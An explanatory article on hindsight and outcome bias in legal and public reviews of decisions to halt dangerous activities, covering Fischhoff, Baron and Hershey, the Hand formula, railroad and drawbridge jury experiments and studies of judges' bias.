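# Hindsight and outcome bias in inquiries into shutdown decisions

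## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable an event was, after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision's quality by how it turned out, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. Psychologists have studied both for about half a century, mostly with students and short written cases. Legal scholars have followed the work closely because courts usually judge conduct after the damage is known.

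Both biases can affect reviews of shutdown decisions. A shutdown decision is a choice about whether to halt an activity, plant, fleet, network or system because of a suspected danger. A review is any later judgment of that choice, whether by a court, public inquiry, regulator, legislature or investigator.

The reviewer knows how things ended and has to judge people who did not. In *Hindsight Bias*, a survey of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) note that the law of many nations lets a court judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. What forensic tests or a search of the accident site revealed afterwards has no bearing on the quality of the decision. In one of their examples, a physician is sued for malpractice over a tumour. The early X-ray looks fine to the unaided eye, but a second physician, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth,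 testifies that the first physician should have spotted it.

The legal rule is close to what psychologists call process accountability, where people answer for how they made a decision, rather than outcome accountability, where they answer for its result.

### What a reviewer can see

An activity may be halted or continued, and the danger may be real or not, which makes four cases. In the table, a danger is "real" only if harm would in fact have followed had the activity gone on. A corroded pipe that happened to hold therefore belongs in the right-hand column, even if running it was reckless.

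| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | No disaster. The reviewer sees what the halt cost, and sees what it prevented only if an inspection or a later event exposes the fault. | No disaster. The reviewer sees what the halt cost. This is a false alarm, though often nobody can prove it. |
| Continued | Disaster, in plain view. | Nothing happens, and usually nobody reviews the decision. |

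If the activity continued, a reviewer can tell whether a halt was needed, because disaster either struck or did not. After a halt she often cannot, since necessary and unnecessary halts can look exactly alike. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, remark that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and that in medicine the outcome of the option not taken is usually unknown. Formal inquiries therefore draw heavily on cases in which the activity continued and disaster followed. An investigator of a flooded plant studies the week in which the managers kept it running and the river rose. She may never hear of the other weeks when they made the same choice on similar evidence and the plant stayed dry.

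Officials can work this out too, and some may choose with the review in mind. A decision is defensive when someone makes it to protect themselves from blame, even though another option looks better for the people they serve. In principle, either halting or refusing to halt could be a defensive decision.

### Telling the two biases apart

Suppose engineers tell the manager of a riverside plant, in writing, that the flood wall has a 5% chance of failing this week. He keeps the plant running and the wall fails. A reviewer reads the memo and accepts the 5% estimate, but still rates the decision worse than she would have if the wall had held. This is outcome bias without hindsight bias, because her estimate of the risk didn't change.

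A different reviewer might have no memo, only rainfall figures and river gauge readings. He shows hindsight bias if he estimates that the wall had a 20% chance of failing, when people with the same readings who did not know about the flood would have said 5%. If he also believes that a manager should close such a plant only when the chance is at least 30%, he will still approve of the decision to keep it open, so the bias will not have changed his verdict.

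Baron and Hershey draw the same distinction by describing two ways that learning of a bad outcome can lower a reviewer's rating of a decision. The reviewer may judge the outcome to have been more likely and rate the decision lower for that reason, or the news may lower the rating directly. In a real review, both can happen at once.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) reported the experiments that started this line of research. Fischhoff gave Israeli university students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. The passages described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two psychotherapy patients. Some students read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added final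 sentence that presented one of the four outcomes, a different one for each group, as what had really happened, so three of the four groups received a false ending. Researchers call judging without knowing the outcome the foresight condition, and judging after hearing it the hindsight condition.

In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome made it look more likely. Students who weren't told the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while students told that the British had won gave them 57.2%. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had looked less likely beforehand, which is worrying for anyone who reviews disasters. However, even the least likely outcome started at 6.3%, well above the risk that most plant managers believe they are running.

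The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the Gurka passage reads that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this sentence 5.78 on average if they believed that the British had won, 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkas had won, and 4.28 if they were given no ending. An investigator who already knows the outcome judges the relevance of facts in much the same way when she searches old memos for warning signs.

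However, assigning a higher probability to a known outcome is not always a mistake. Somebody who hears that the Gurkas won has learned something about Gurka soldiers, and Fischhoff concedes that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a one-off war. (Deciding when an outcome is fair evidence about the decision is a separate and harder question.) His next two experiments mostly avoid this difficulty by asking what uninformed people would say, which can be compared with what such people do say. In one, 80 students read the passages with endings and tried to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. In the other, 94 students, only some of whom had been given an ending to ignore, tried to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not heard the outcome.

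The students were bad at guessing what uninformed people would have thought, which is very nearly a reviewer's job. Knowing the outcome still raised their estimates of its likelihood by 9.2 points on average when they tried to answer as if they didn't know it, and by 8.7 points when they tried to answer as other people who didn't know it would have. Neither figure differs significantly from the 10.8 points in the experiment where nobody tried to ignore the outcome.

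### Three levels and their causes

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict events ("I knew it would happen"). Lawyers use "foreseeability" differently, and the legal sense is the one that matters in a review. In law, it means whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm from the information available at the time.

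To detect memory distortion, a researcher has to record a person's forecast before an event and ask the person to recall it afterwards. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, did this for President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, people gave probabilities for events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to those that had not. In an accident inquiry, witnesses can misremember their earlier forecasts in this way, but a reviewer who arrives after the accident has no forecast to misremember.

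The three levels do not always change in the same direction. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which people's memories of their expectations shifted by 7.2 points towards the outcome they had learned, while their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and of inevitability by 8.5. So a witness may sincerely misremember having been worried and still regard the accident as unforeseeable. Roese and Vohs themselves describe the evidence for separate levels as sparse.

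They distinguish cognitive, metacognitive and motivational causes. The cognitive causes are failures of recollection, knowledge updating and sensemaking. In knowledge updating, people fold the new fact into what they already know, and the memories that agree with it grow stronger while the rest stay dormant. The fact need not concern the thing they judged. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, reports that the original work also found the bias when people learned the true values of other objects in the same domain, and that the bias was accompanied by better estimates for new objects. In this respect, hindsight bias may be a by-product of learning.

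Sensemaking, or building an explanation, probably matters most to an inquiry, because an inquiry's purpose is to produce an explanation. The bias grows as the explanation gets better. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation that removes the surprise. Fischhoff compares working back from a known ending to solving a maze in reverse, which hides the places where someone entering at the front could have got lost.

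The metacognitive cause is that people take the ease with which they now understand an outcome as a sign that it must have been likely. Roese and Vohs class the need to see the world as orderly and the wish to avoid blame as motivational causes. A person who fears blame for an accident has no obvious reason to insist that anybody could have seen it coming, so motives may well bias witnesses and reviewers in different directions.

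### How large is hindsight bias?

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people in the hindsight condition give a higher estimate than the average person in the foresight condition. An earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), covered 122 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.17, which converts to a d of roughly 0.35. The two estimates agree well, and both are modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the bias was perhaps less worrying than the literature commonly assumed.

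Both meta-analyses found that "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities, produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what an inquiry examines. They also found that effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. Fischhoff reports in his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that simply warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

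Attempts to replicate the original work have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked students to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found the bias again. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the average effect as d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians in a preregistered study, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), and found no significant difference between the conditions. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave d = 0.12. One failed replication does not outweigh the many studies that have found the bias, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.12 on nearly the same task suggests that the effect depends substantially on the people and the materials.

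Some people who know an outcome can evidently still judge its likelihood as if they didn't, though this may also depend on how the question is put. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged under hindsight instructions gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 59%. When they judged again under foresight instructions, the average fell to about 49%, a drop as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students, who were only asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome, hardly reduced their bias.

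### The heart operation

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to hold the probabilities fixed, so that people can't rate a decision lower because they now think it was riskier. Baron and Hershey did this by stating the probabilities in each case. Their best-known case is a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to age 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

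Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated this decision and 14 others on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's choice averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the gap was 0.70. Each student saw both versions, placed far apart, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which will have reduced the effect. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias.

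Four further experiments dealt with alternative explanations. In the fourth, hospital staff performed the operation and the physician only made the decision, so the students had no reason to blame the physician for clumsy surgery. They still gave successful decisions better marks. They also predicted that physicians with good outcomes would be more competent in future.

The third experiment replaced medicine with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the description says. This removed the possibility that the students suspected a doctor of having extra knowledge, yet the gap was if anything wider, at about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Baron and Hershey also revealed what the rejected option would have paid. Ratings of the decision were about 5 points lower when the rejected gamble would have turned out better than when it would have turned out worse. In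 the terms of the four cases, people rated a cautious choice lower when they learned that the avoided risk would have turned out well.

In the fifth experiment, the bias led students to trust a classmate more after a worse choice that won than after a better choice that lost. The students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, with a red card worth $20 to each. The classmate drew once from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then once from an ordinary deck. A red card from the mystery deck was a good reason to stay with it, and a black card was a good reason to switch. The classmate switched in either case, so the losing classmate had played better than the winning one. Among students who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. Among those who read about the losses, three became more willing and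 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes of outcome bias. A death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating, although this explained only part of the effect in their data. Some students seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait of a person. Others applied the sensible rule that bad results tend to come from bad decisions too broadly, using it even when they already had all the relevant information.

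A sample of 20 is small, and the size of the effect remained uncertain for many years. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read only one version, as a reviewer would, and had to answer questions about the 8% risk and the result before giving a rating. When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death (d = 1.10). When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Even after the patient's death, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of zero. These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single scenario. Every participant was told an outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

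Most of Baron and Hershey's students thought that outcomes should not count, but most participants in the 2023 replication thought that they should, a difference that matters for inquiries. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale in every group. Only 44 people leaned towards ignoring outcomes, and they too rated the decision higher after success than after failure (1.71 against 0.96, d = 0.64). That estimate is imprecise because the group was so small (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). The large majority, however, were applying their own standard when they gave a lower mark after a death, and following a reminder to ignore the outcome would have meant giving up that standard.

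The evidence on moral judgments is less settled. *No harm, no foul* (Gino, Moore and Bazerman) reported six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more strongly when it happened to end badly. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeated a related experiment in which chance determined the outcome, and its main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the original result.

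None of these cases involves an order to stop something dangerous. Experiments that do, including several on precautions against accidents, need separate treatment.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

In law, a culpably bad decision of this kind is usually called negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Foreseeability is part of the test, since nobody can take care against a harm that no reasonable person could have anticipated. Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times its size (L), or B < P × L.

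Suppose closing a plant for inspection costs $10 million, an accident would cost $1 billion, and closure would remove the danger entirely. If the evidence at the time supports a 0.8% probability of an accident, the expected loss is $8 million. That is less than the cost of closing, so the manager who keeps the plant open is not negligent. The break-even probability is 1%. A decision-maker's halt threshold is the probability of disaster above which they order a halt, and for a manager who follows the formula, it is also 1%.

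If news of the accident then doubles the probability a reviewer assigns to it, as it roughly did for Fischhoff's students, 0.8% becomes about 1.6%, the expected loss rises to $16 million, and the reviewer finds the manager negligent on the same evidence. Had the original probability been 0.1%, doubling it would not have changed the verdict, because the expected loss would be $2 million, still far less than $10 million. A modest hindsight bias is therefore most likely to change the verdict in close cases.

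A reviewer who keeps strictly to the formula avoids outcome bias, because the formula doesn't include the result of the decision. But hindsight bias can still distort P if nobody wrote it down before the accident and the reviewer has to estimate it afterwards.

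## Is a refusal to stop judged more harshly once an accident has happened?

Laypeople judging mock cases judge a refusal to stop much more harshly once an accident has happened. It is much less certain how large the difference would be in a real review. Only one of the main experiments involves an order to stop something, and its two groups received different facts as well as different outcomes.

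### The railroad case

Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, used the case of a freight railroad with a bad stretch of track. The US National Transportation Safety Board had ordered the company to stop running trains there until it improved the track. In the foresight condition, participants decided whether to lift the order. In the hindsight condition, the trains had legally kept running because the order had not yet taken effect. An accident then damaged a river and harmed the people and businesses along it. Participants decided whether the railroad, which already owed them compensation, should also pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

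Punitive damages require more than negligence. To find the railroad liable for them, participants had to conclude either that it had acted out of malice or that it knew of a grave danger, that the danger was a foreseeable and probable result of its conduct, and that ignoring it was a gross departure from ordinary care. They had to judge the risk as it stood before the accident. The experimenters tried to give the foresight group matching criteria.

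The lay participants were 277 people eligible for jury service. The other 95 were American state judges, some from appeal and supreme courts, who answered by post before attending a course in law and economics.

| | Laypeople, foresight | Laypeople, hindsight | Judges, foresight | Judges, hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided against the railroad | 33% | 67% | 15% | 25% |
| Average estimate of the probability of a serious accident | 34% | 59% | 20% | 36% |
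| Was there a grave danger? (0 = no, 9 = yes) | 3.50 | 6.08 | 2.45 | 4.28 |
| Quality of a decision to let the trains run (−3 to +3) | 0.96 | −0.33 | 1.73 | 0.96 |

The share of laypeople who decided against the railroad was twice as high after the accident. Among judges, it was ten points higher, but this difference is not statistically significant with 47 judges in each group. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these percentages runs from about 6 points lower to about 26 points higher. Hastie and Viscusi think a larger sample would almost certainly have shown an effect. The judges' other answers support this view, since their estimates of both the probability and the danger were significantly higher in hindsight.

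The last row of the table is the most relevant to a refusal to stop. Both groups rated the same hypothetical jury decision to let the railroad keep operating. Laypeople mildly approved of it before the accident and mildly disapproved afterwards. The judges' average rating was also significantly lower after the accident, though on balance they still considered the decision sound.

The lay verdicts seem to have changed mostly because the perceived risk changed. In the foresight group, 40% of those who put the probability between 25% and 50% decided against the railroad, as did 79% of those who put it higher. In the hindsight group, 53% did so with estimates between 40% and 60%, and 89% with estimates between 65% and 80%. People with similar estimates therefore gave fairly similar verdicts, whether or not they knew about the accident. But high estimates were much more common in the hindsight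 group. Nearly half of that group put the probability at 65% or more, while fewer than a quarter of the foresight group put it at 55% or more. This suggests hindsight bias more than outcome bias, although some people may have settled on a verdict first and then chosen a number to fit it.

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) describe the lay half of the study more fully in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*. Their paper uses the same data, so it is not a second confirmation. Half of the participants answered as jurors giving a verdict and half as citizens giving a personal opinion, and hindsight affected the jurors' verdicts slightly less. The hindsight condition also varied the damage done by the accident, which was either $240,000 or $24 million.

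### Applying the Hand formula

Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. If an accident costs $24 million, the Hand formula requires the repair whenever

P > B / L = 2.3 / 24 ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6%. The judges in the foresight condition put the probability at 20% on average, which makes the expected loss $4.8 million, about twice the cost of the repair. On the laypeople's average of 34%, it is about $8.2 million.

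By the participants' own estimates, running trains on the unrepaired track failed the test before anything had gone wrong. Of the 47 judges in the foresight condition, 37 put the risk at 10% or more, yet only seven would have kept the order in force. This is partly excusable, because the $24 million figure appeared only in the hindsight version and the calculation leaves out whatever the railroad would lose while no trains ran. Still, it is hard to treat the foresight verdicts as right and the hindsight verdicts as wrong.

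No judge in the hindsight condition ruled against the railroad unless, by that judge's own estimate, the expected loss was at least 3.65 times the cost of the repair, a much higher ratio than the formula requires. Hastie and Viscusi count this in the judges' favour, since punitive damages are for conduct worse than negligence. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, a critique of the study, Lempert (1999) objects that nothing in the theory of punitive damages or of risk management makes 3.65 the proper threshold.

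Hastie, Schkade and Payne found that the size of the loss had no effect on any of their measures of the laypeople's judgments. When the accident did $24 million of damage, 68% found the railroad liable for punitive damages, and when it did $240,000 of damage, 66% did. Yet the Hand test would not require a $2.3 million repair to prevent a $240,000 loss, even if the accident were certain.

The result also suggests that the harsher verdicts were not a reaction to the scale of the damage, since a loss a hundred times larger produced no more condemnation. Hastie and Viscusi had worried that severe losses make an accident look more probable in retrospect, but Lempert points out that their own data do not support this. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999), however, reports that findings across the wider literature are inconsistent, but that most studies link more severe injuries with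 harsher judgments of fault.

Participants may have been rational to ignore the amount. As Lempert argues, the damage that the railroad should have expected is what matters, and an accident can happen to be mild. Nobody asked the participants how much damage they would have expected. They may also have cared more about the probability than about sums of money. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), a series of experiments on how people apply the formula, reports as one of its main findings that people give the most weight to the probability of harm. If reviewers generally do the same, hindsight bias distorts the figure that influences them most.

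A shutdown decision often concerns a small chance of a very large loss, and laypeople seem to judge such cases especially badly. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a series of accident cases. They misapplied the rules of negligence, and their errors were particularly large when the probability was low and the loss was large.

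### A drawbridge in winter

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford University undergraduates a case in which the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter. If ice or debris jams under the bridge, the river may flood. An operator on duty all winter could raise the bridge in time, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. The break-even probability of a flood is therefore 10% a year, and the instructions gave the students this figure and told them to decide by it.

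Each student listened to a tape of about half an hour, with slides. The foresight group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. The hindsight group heard a trial. The city had not hired anyone, a barge had broken loose and lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. Both versions had the same six witnesses, played by the same actors, and their evidence was mixed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the bridge. The current dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector remembered four or five cases in 40 years, but could not recall the occasions.

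In the foresight group, 24% (6 of 25) wanted the operator. In the hindsight group, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable for not having one. A third group heard the trial with a warning about hindsight, and 56.0% (14 of 25) held the city liable. At the start, the judge asked this group to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of ways the flood might not have happened. The city's lawyer also asked them to picture the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter watching for floods.

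The groups are small, so the percentages are rough. Combining the two hindsight groups gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 54 percentage points for the gap between foresight and hindsight. The figures are also compatible with a warning that reduces findings of liability by 25 points, so the evidence that the warning failed is weaker than it looks. Still, the result agrees with Fischhoff's conclusion about warnings. Kamin and Rachlinski note that successful attempts to reduce hindsight bias in other studies made people state reasons why something else could have happened, whereas their own students only had to think about other possible outcomes.

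The students' probability estimates were higher overall in hindsight. Those who favoured the precaution gave an average of 15.9% in foresight and 17.8% in hindsight, while those who did not gave 7.0% and 6.5%. Knowing about the flood hardly changed the average within either group, but it put more students above the 10% line. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that some students may have decided about liability first and then chosen a number on the appropriate side of the line to justify their decision. For those students, the effect would look more like outcome bias.

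They also allow that the error might lie with the foresight group, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Peters remarked in 1999 that researchers had not tested which estimates were closer to the truth. He added that even if the hindsight estimates were more accurate, judging defendants by them would impose a standard that would not have seemed appropriate to a reasonable person in their position.

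### Lempert's objections

Lempert, a professor of law and sociology at the University of Michigan, obtained the railroad study's materials from Hastie. The two versions differed in more than whether the accident had happened. In the foresight version, participants read that derailments usually do little damage beyond a spill that the railroad has to clean up. Most of the cars were empty, and most loads were dry materials such as gravel and coal, which would not travel far in a river. Many trains included a single tank car of detergent, which could kill fish and disrupt a trout hatchery if the car fell in and burst. Participants read twice that no train had ever derailed at the bridge.

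The hindsight version omitted the reassurance about the usual effects of a derailment and mentioned the bridge's clean record only once. Participants learned that a rock had punctured a car holding 19,000 gallons of detergent and that the hatchery might never recover. Lempert argues that even people with no hindsight bias might have given higher estimates after reading this version. This is his most damaging point because it applies to every row of the table, including the ratings of the decision to let the trains run.

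The hindsight group also learned of an earlier finding that the railroad had been negligent. Participants who knew some law could have taken this as a hint that the accident was foreseeable.

The two groups also answered different questions. Someone who dislikes the government ordering a company to stop work might vote to lift the order, but then vote to punish the company after a derailment, without having changed their mind about the risk. Lempert suggests that this may be why the verdicts changed proportionally more than the probability estimates did. In addition, the foresight group had to say how dangerous the trains seemed to them, while the hindsight group had to say what an expert railroad should have known. An accident can reveal a cause that a competent company would have looked for.

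The oil company Exxon, which was facing $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, helped pay for the study. Lempert thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the research for that reason, and he vouches for Hastie's integrity. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, makes similar criticisms of the wider programme of research on punitive damages that Exxon largely funded. He writes that the simulated trials were very brief and that the information in them overwhelmingly favoured the plaintiff.

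Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, reject Lempert's criticisms of their methods but do not answer them in detail. They note that a peer-reviewed journal published the study. They also state that the two groups had exactly the same information apart from the accident. That claim is hard to reconcile with the passages Lempert quotes from the materials.

Their main defence is that judges and laypeople saw the same two versions, so any fault in the wording would have affected both groups and cannot explain why the judges' verdicts changed less. This reasonably defends the comparison between judges and laypeople, provided that the faults affected both groups equally, though a judge might be quicker than a layperson to see what a finding of negligence implies. It does not defend the comparison between foresight and hindsight, which shows how much harsher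 people become after an accident.

The drawbridge experiment is less vulnerable because its witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions, and the costs and the 10% rule were identical. But one version was a committee hearing and the other a trial, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that estimating a risk and assigning blame may be fundamentally different tasks.

### The same question after both outcomes

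Researchers can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question about a decision already made and varying only the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) did this in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*.

The first case concerns a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she took precautions against flooding. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers' houses instead. In one version, the river stays low all season. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die. The analysis covered 169 people, who each read one version.

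People who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had weaker reasons to expect none. They also rated her as more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. The questions and the farmer's knowledge when she made her choice were the same in both versions, so Lempert's main objections do not apply. But as in the replication of the heart case, some of the gap may come from readers giving her credit when things ended well.

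Kneer and Skoczeń then tested statistically how the outcome led to harsher judgments. Blame seemed to increase mainly because people thought the farmer had worse reasons for her belief, and partly because this made her seem more negligent. Changes in perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of the effect on punishment, and the rest came directly from the outcome. A reviewer who estimates the risk correctly might therefore still recommend a heavier penalty after a disaster.

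The outcome had much less influence when the same people assessed both endings. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence of a real bias, since it suggests that people, on reflection, do not think the ending should matter so much. But a reviewer normally sees only one ending.

The farmer and the city of Duluth were deciding whether to buy protection for something that would continue either way, not whether to halt it. A halt also deprives people of what the activity provides, so reviewers might make more allowance for someone who was reluctant to order one. Of the three studies, only the railroad study could have detected this, and it has the weakest design.

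### What a real trial would add

The participants did not discuss the case with each other before deciding. Hastie and Viscusi agree that this is a good reason for caution, but they cite research on groups to argue that discussion is unlikely to cure a strong bias. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, is a little more hopeful and reads the evidence as showing that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. He adds that simulations can show that a bias exists but are the wrong way to estimate its size in actual trials.

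According to Harvard Law School's summary of *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book on the research programme that Vidmar criticised, deliberation raised awards instead of moderating them. But that finding is about the size of awards, and a group could agree on larger sums without being more likely to find a defendant liable.

Real trials also have higher stakes and fuller facts, and Peters thinks the combination could weaken the bias significantly even if no single feature would remove it. The railroad video lasted 15 minutes, whereas the defence in a real case would spend much longer on what the company knew before the accident. Lempert suggests that jurors immersed in such evidence may manage to take the earlier point of view, even if simply telling them to do so fails. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. A public inquiry, which may have months to go through old memos, would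 be a better test than a short trial. But many decisions about liability involve no jury. Kamin and Rachlinski note that most civil cases settle before trial, based on what lawyers, clients and mediators think of them.

### How different were the judges?

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that courts should rely more on judges and less on juries. They based this on the share of verdicts against the railroad, which was 34 points higher in hindsight than in foresight among laypeople but only ten points higher among judges. But the lay figure combines people who answered as jurors with people who answered as citizens. Lempert obtained the separate results, in which the share rose from 37% in foresight to 59% in hindsight for jurors, and from 29% to 75% for citizens. The judges' ten points should therefore be compared with the jurors' 22, and with samples of this size the difference could easily be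 chance.

Hindsight shifted the two groups' probability estimates by even more similar amounts. In the juror role, the average was 37% in foresight and 56% in hindsight, while the judges' averages were 20% and 36%. Lempert reports relative increases of 51% for the jurors and 80% for the judges, which make the judges look worse. In percentage points, the judges look slightly better, with a rise of 16 against the jurors' 19. Relative increases tend to look large when the starting point is low, so odds are a fairer measure. The odds implied by the average estimate slightly more than doubled in both groups, close to what Fischhoff found with his students in 1975.

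The clear difference between the judges and the mock jurors was their starting point. Before any accident, the judges thought the track much safer and were less than half as likely to keep the order in force. Hastie and Viscusi attribute the judges' steadier verdicts to experience on the bench. Lempert suspects that a course in law and economics attracts judges who are friendlier to business than most. In a separate analysis of the judges' answers, Viscusi (1999) himself describes their retrospective estimates of risk as a form of hindsight bias, and MacCoun mentions two other studies that found the bias in professional judges. A judge with the same bias as a juror but a lower starting estimate of the risk would still rule against the railroad less often.

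## Are judges, experts and investigators less affected?

Professionals are mostly no less affected than other people. Judges, doctors, pilots and insolvency specialists have all shown hindsight bias, outcome bias or both in experiments, and long experience seems to offer little protection. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports in its review of the evidence that a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no difference between experts and non-experts. The clearest exception is American judges ruling on police searches.

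The judges in the railroad study showed that professionals can be more lenient than laypeople without being less biased. A useful test of bias therefore compares professionals who know the outcome with similar professionals who don't, or who have heard a different one.

### Judges and insolvency specialists

Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case, either with or without the harm that followed, and asked how foreseeable the harm was and whether the defendant had been negligent. Judges who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The difference in perceived foreseeability statistically explained the difference in verdicts. The judges were 31 years old on average and had at most eight years of experience, so the result may not hold for senior judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*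 summarises the study.

The effect appeared when the judges rated the foreseeability of the particular harm that had occurred, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they rated the foreseeability of harm in general. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the groups understood the general question differently, since judges who knew the outcome would think of it while the others had to guess what "harm" meant.

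*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes an experiment on American federal magistrate judges, first published in 2001. The judges read about a prisoner who had appealed after a court dismissed his lawsuit and penalised him for bringing a claim he knew to be hopeless. One group read that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, another that it had cancelled it, and a third that it had ordered a milder one. All 165 judges who answered then chose which of the three results had been most likely on the facts of the case.

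Among judges who read that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% chose that result, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% in the other two groups. Across the three groups, the percentages choosing the result they had read about added up to 172%, when they would have added up to about 100% if the news had made no difference. But an appeal court's ruling is evidence of how appeal courts treat such penalties, so the judges had some reason to take it into account. They were also making a prediction, which is easier to separate from blame than a finding of negligence is.

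Insolvency specialists are closer to investigators, because they examine why a company failed and whether its directors should pay. Strohmaier and colleagues recruited 727 of them across Europe, with an average of 21 years of experience, and analysed the answers of the 633 who had spent long enough reading the case. In the case, a new chief executive proposes a risky plan to rescue a struggling company. Half the participants read only this, and the other half also read that the company went bankrupt, with heavy losses for its employees, suppliers and small shareholders.

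Hindsight bias was small. The average estimate of the probability of bankruptcy was 48.5% in foresight and 52.1% in hindsight (d = 0.20). The average rating of the plan worsened much more, from 4.83 to 6.19 on a scale where 11 is the worst (d of about 0.66, calculated from the reported averages). Agreement that the chief executive was legally responsible rose from 2.39 to 2.82 on a seven-point scale, so participants still disagreed on average. The worse rating of the plan looks mostly like outcome bias, though some of the change may be reasonable. Unlike the heart operation case, this case did not include the odds of success, so the bankruptcy may have been evidence about the quality of the plan.

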